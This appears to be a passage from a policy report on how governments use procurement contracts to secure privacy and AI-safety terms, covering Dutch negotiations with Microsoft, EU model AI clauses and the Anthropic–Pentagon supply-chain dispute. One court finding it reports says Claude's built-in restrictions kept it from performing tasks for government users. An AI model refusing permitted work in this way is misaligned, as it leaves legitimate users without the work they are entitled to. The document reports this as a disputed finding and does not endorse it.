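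The assessment examined diagnostic data, the records that software keeps of how people use it. Privacy Company's *The Hague Forum for Cloud Contracting* reports that Office sent many kinds of personal data to Microsoft's servers, and that the government's administrators could not prevent or review this. Microsoft also reserved the right to change what it collected and to use the data for its own purposes.

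Microsoft and the central government agreed on new terms in May 2019. Microsoft could use the data for only three purposes, and not for profiling, data analytics, market research or advertising. Privacy Company's *Microsoft improves privacy terms for Office for all organisations* also lists an agreement on how to make data truly anonymous, and effective audit rights for the government.

Privacy Company then checked whether Microsoft had changed its products as well as the contract. In three assessments in May and June 2019, it found that Microsoft had dealt with all eight risks it had identified in the desktop version of Office. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that SLM Rijk no longer had data protection objections to Office, Windows 10 Enterprise or Azure. Each government body still had to decide for itself whether to use them.

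Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* explains that Microsoft hadn't yet made the same improvements to the web version and mobile apps, and mistakenly believed that the new terms didn't cover all the data its mobile apps handled. Officials who had read only the contract would have assumed that the apps complied. The hiring-software firm could make the same mistake if it won a promise about bias and then stopped running its own tests.

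#### Why Microsoft agreed

The size of the Dutch contract can't fully explain Microsoft's concessions. If each workstation brought in €200 a year (an invented figure), the contract would be worth €60 million annually, or about 0.05% of Microsoft's $126 billion revenue in the year to June 2019.

The law probably mattered more. Under the GDPR, an organisation that finds a high risk it can't reduce must consult its data protection authority before it goes ahead, and the authority can forbid the use. The Dutch regulator had already investigated Windows 10 in 2017, so Microsoft had good reason to take that power seriously. Microsoft also sold the same software to companies across Europe bound by the same law, and any of them could read the published assessments.

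The government's position also had a weakness. Ministers wrote in the letter to parliament that government bodies needed current versions of the software to stay secure. The government could hardly have used old versions for years while waiting for a better offer, and replacing Office on 300,000 workstations would have been slow and expensive.

#### Did other customers benefit?

At first the new terms covered only government departments and affiliated bodies that bought under the central agreement, according to SLM Microsoft Rijk's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft*. Dutch town councils and hospitals had to use Microsoft's ordinary contract.

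In November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would offer new privacy terms to all its commercial customers worldwide, and acknowledged that the Dutch ministry had helped develop them. Hon and colleagues had expected changes negotiated in large deals to reach the standard terms, and this is the clearest example.

Once Microsoft has changed Office's data collection for the Dutch state, it can promise the same change to small businesses at little extra cost. Audits cost more with each customer that has a right to them, and Privacy Company describes the audit right as one for the Dutch central government.

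SLM Rijk also tried to get other public buyers to join in. In August 2019 the ministry and the EU institutions' privacy regulator started the Hague Forum, where public bodies could compare their contracts with large software companies. According to Privacy Company, the forum's premise was that customers could change suppliers' terms only by "collectively imposing our own". Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams* reports that Dutch universities later got special privacy terms as well, and shared the cost of a further assessment with the government.

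#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Privacy Company later assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and summarises using an organisation's emails and documents. It did so for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges. In December 2024 SURF announced that the assessment had found four high risks and advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being.

Some of the risks were similar to those in Office, such as unclear information about what Microsoft collected. Another risk concerned the model's behaviour, since Copilot could give false or incomplete information about people and users might trust it too readily. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so the universities had a legal reason to raise this risk.

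After further talks with Microsoft, an updated assessment in September 2025 found no remaining high risks. It rated two risks as medium: inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and how long Microsoft kept data about Copilot's use. Microsoft could explain better what data it collects by rewriting documents, but negotiation cannot stop a language model from making mistakes. The universities still got a published description of the problem, which they could use to decide what staff may do with Copilot.

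### What European regulators found in 2023

Most public bodies have no equivalent of SLM Rijk. By the time the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, began investigating public bodies' cloud services in February 2022, it had acknowledged that these bodies might struggle to obtain technology that complied with EU privacy rules, according to National Law Review.

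Twenty-two authorities took part and contacted about 100 public bodies in sectors such as health, tax and education (EDPB, *74th plenary meeting*). Belgium's authority also sent a questionnaire to companies that supply IT to public bodies (Belgian Data Protection Authority, *Cloud services in the public sector*, 2023).

The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, use of cloud-based services by the public sector* (2023) found that public bodies struggled to negotiate contracts suited to their needs, because the large providers had much more power and offered standard terms. Some bodies knew little about the sub-processors handling their data, or had no practical way to object to a new one. Some had never carried out an impact assessment.

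These findings support the view that suppliers in a concentrated market can impose their terms even on governments. But a public body that never did an assessment may not have known what to ask for, and its contract would look the same as that of a body that asked for changes and got none. The investigation didn't choose public bodies at random, so it can't show how often each of these happened.

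The board didn't accept weak bargaining power as an excuse. It advised public bodies to negotiate together, put privacy requirements in the tender from the start, check what audits the contract allows, and renegotiate where necessary.

A regulator's order against a large customer can improve a supplier's contract when the customer's own requests haven't. The European Commission buys Microsoft software for tens of thousands of staff, yet in March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the law, partly because the contract didn't specify clearly enough what data Microsoft could collect and why. The supervisor ordered changes. By July 2025 the Commission had obtained better terms from Microsoft, and the supervisor closed the case. DORA's rules for banks also improve suppliers' contracts by regulating the buyer.

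### The EU's model clauses for buying AI

A public body that wants safety obligations in its contract can start from a published draft. Jeroen Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, wrote the September 2023 version, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*. It built on clauses that the city of Amsterdam had developed for buying algorithms. An EU network of public buyers released an update in March 2025, after the AI Act became law. The update has a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter one for other AI, and a commentary, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

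Suppose a city attaches the full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), to its contract for the hiring software. The clauses largely follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes, and would give the city most of what the suppliers' standard contracts lack:

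- **Testing.** The software firm must test the system before delivery, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The city could insist that average scores for equally qualified men and women differ by no more than one point.
- **Records.** The system must automatically log events while it runs, so an investigator could reconstruct how it handled a rejected applicant.
- **Audits.** The city can check whether the firm complies with the clauses, and the firm must cooperate.
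- **Faults.** If the firm has reason to believe that the system no longer meets the clauses, it must correct it and inform the city. This covers a model that starts to mark women down, even if nobody has attacked it.

The lighter version also provides for risk management, technical documentation, logging and record-keeping, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*.

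A public tender can give the buyer more bargaining power. In the simplest EU procedure, a city publishes the contract with the tender and can't negotiate its terms afterwards, so suppliers, who usually write the terms themselves, have to accept the city's if they want to bid. But if no suitable company bids, the city will have to weaken the clauses or do without the software.

The clauses deal only with AI. They leave subjects such as payment, intellectual property and liability to the main contract, which could still set a low cap on liability. They bind the software firm but not the model provider, so the firm may promise the city an audit that it can't get from Anthropic. From December 2027, Article 25(4) of the AI Act should help the firm get the provider to cooperate.

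#### Do public buyers use them?

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a 2025 article that described the clauses as "rapidly becoming" a source of best practice for private AI contracts. That suggests lawyers were reading them, but a clause copied into a first draft can still be removed in negotiation. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed contracts that contain the clauses, or an account of a major model provider accepting them.

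The European Commission calls the EU model contractual AI clauses a working document that doesn't reflect its official position, and leaves each buyer responsible for how it uses them. The 2023 version likewise asked public bodies to judge case by case whether each part was sufficient and proportionate (Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses*). This flexibility is sensible for a city that wants a chatbot to answer parking questions, but it also means the supplier knows the city is free to drop any clause the supplier dislikes.

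### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, Anthropic wanted to keep safety obligations in the contract and the department wanted them removed.

The Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work already allowed uses that it forbids to other customers, including offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and attack targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

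That autumn the Department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company's products from sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

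Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designations followed a few days later.

#### Each side's reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, so in his view requiring use to be "lawful" is a weak limit.

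The Department argued that elected officials and military commanders, not a software company, should decide how to fight within the law. It also worried that a commander under attack couldn't wait for a company to respond. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had told the Department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Department, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

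But the two limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Department's systems, it couldn't see the Department's requests, change the model or switch it off. Like a customer without an audit right, Anthropic might never have found out if the military had broken the usage policy.

As a buyer, the Department already had much of what the hiring-software firm wants. Its deployed models didn't change, and the Department and the cloud companies tested each new model before approving it. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said its agreement included safeguards. Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

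#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
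| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Department acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential |
| Was Claude a risk? | No more than any other "black box" model | Yes, its built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The exclusion was lawful |

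The judges disagreed partly because they used different definitions, but they also read the facts differently. One of the refused tasks came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

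The Washington majority relied on the order of events. Amodei had called for limits on military AI for years, and the Department had kept doing business with him. It acted only when the negotiations failed, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) recounts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion.

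Both courts accepted that the Department could choose another supplier. They disagreed about whether it could also exclude Anthropic from its contractors' products. Lin also blocked the order that would have stopped contractors from dealing with Anthropic, even on civilian work, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The exclusion shows why governments can remove a supplier from a chain of contracts much more easily than they can make it accept a safety duty. A contractor can stop buying Claude without anyone's consent, but it can't give the government an audit of Claude unless Anthropic agrees.

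#### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

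The Department had used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, but has since switched to other companies' models, according to BBC reporting in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to finish the switch by the end of August. The switch took longer because so many of its systems contained Claude, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The Department has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

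The Department therefore got what it wanted by changing suppliers. Competition helps a buyer whose supplier refuses an audit, but it also helps a buyer who wants to escape a supplier's safety limits, because either needs only one willing rival. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which will make other providers more cautious about insisting on similar limits.

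Anthropic warns in its petition that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain about what they may use.

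### Can governments regulate AI through their purchases?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, argues that governments rely too heavily on procurement to control AI. A public buyer has to turn a principle such as fairness into a precise requirement, check whether the product meets it, and penalise the supplier if it doesn't. Few agencies have the expertise to write and check such requirements, or the bargaining power to penalise a supplier they may depend on. The buyer also has a conflict of interest, since it usually wants to start using the product soon. Sanchez-Graells would have an independent authority check public-sector AI.

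Jessica Tillipman, who called GSA's neutrality requirement unworkable, also doubts that contracts are a good way to settle questions of public policy, since an agency may lack the knowledge or leverage to negotiate a good one. The Pentagon dispute illustrates another problem, which better-trained officials wouldn't solve, that a government can demand a safety obligation one year and its removal the next without a vote in the legislature. In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

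Pooled buying is a good way to address the shortage of expertise, because councils can split the cost of an assessment, as banks do with pooled audits. It also gives councils more leverage. If 50 town councils each paid €20,000 a year for the same hiring software, together they would negotiate a contract worth €1 million a year, and could use the assessment's findings to explain what they wanted changed.

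A council can use a published model clause to request an audit right without hiring a lawyer to draft one, but the clause gives the council no extra bargaining power if the supplier declines it.

The Dutch result depended on more than pooled purchasing. SLM Rijk spoke for the whole central government, had an independent report that identified specific faults, and was backed by a law that could have stopped the government from using the product. It also asked for changes that Microsoft could cheaply extend to all its customers. The European Commission was a large buyer too, but it got adequate terms only after a regulator intervened.

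A group of public buyers seeking notice of faults in a model's behaviour would have some of these advantages. The provider could send the same notice to every customer at little cost, and paired tests could supply the evidence. But the buyers would lack legal backing. No privacy rule clearly forbids a council from using a model whose provider stays silent about a bias, so the provider could refuse without making its product unlawful to buy. If it did, the councils would need a second supplier ready. Even the Pentagon, with several willing suppliers and a presidential order behind it, needed more than six months to stop using Claude.
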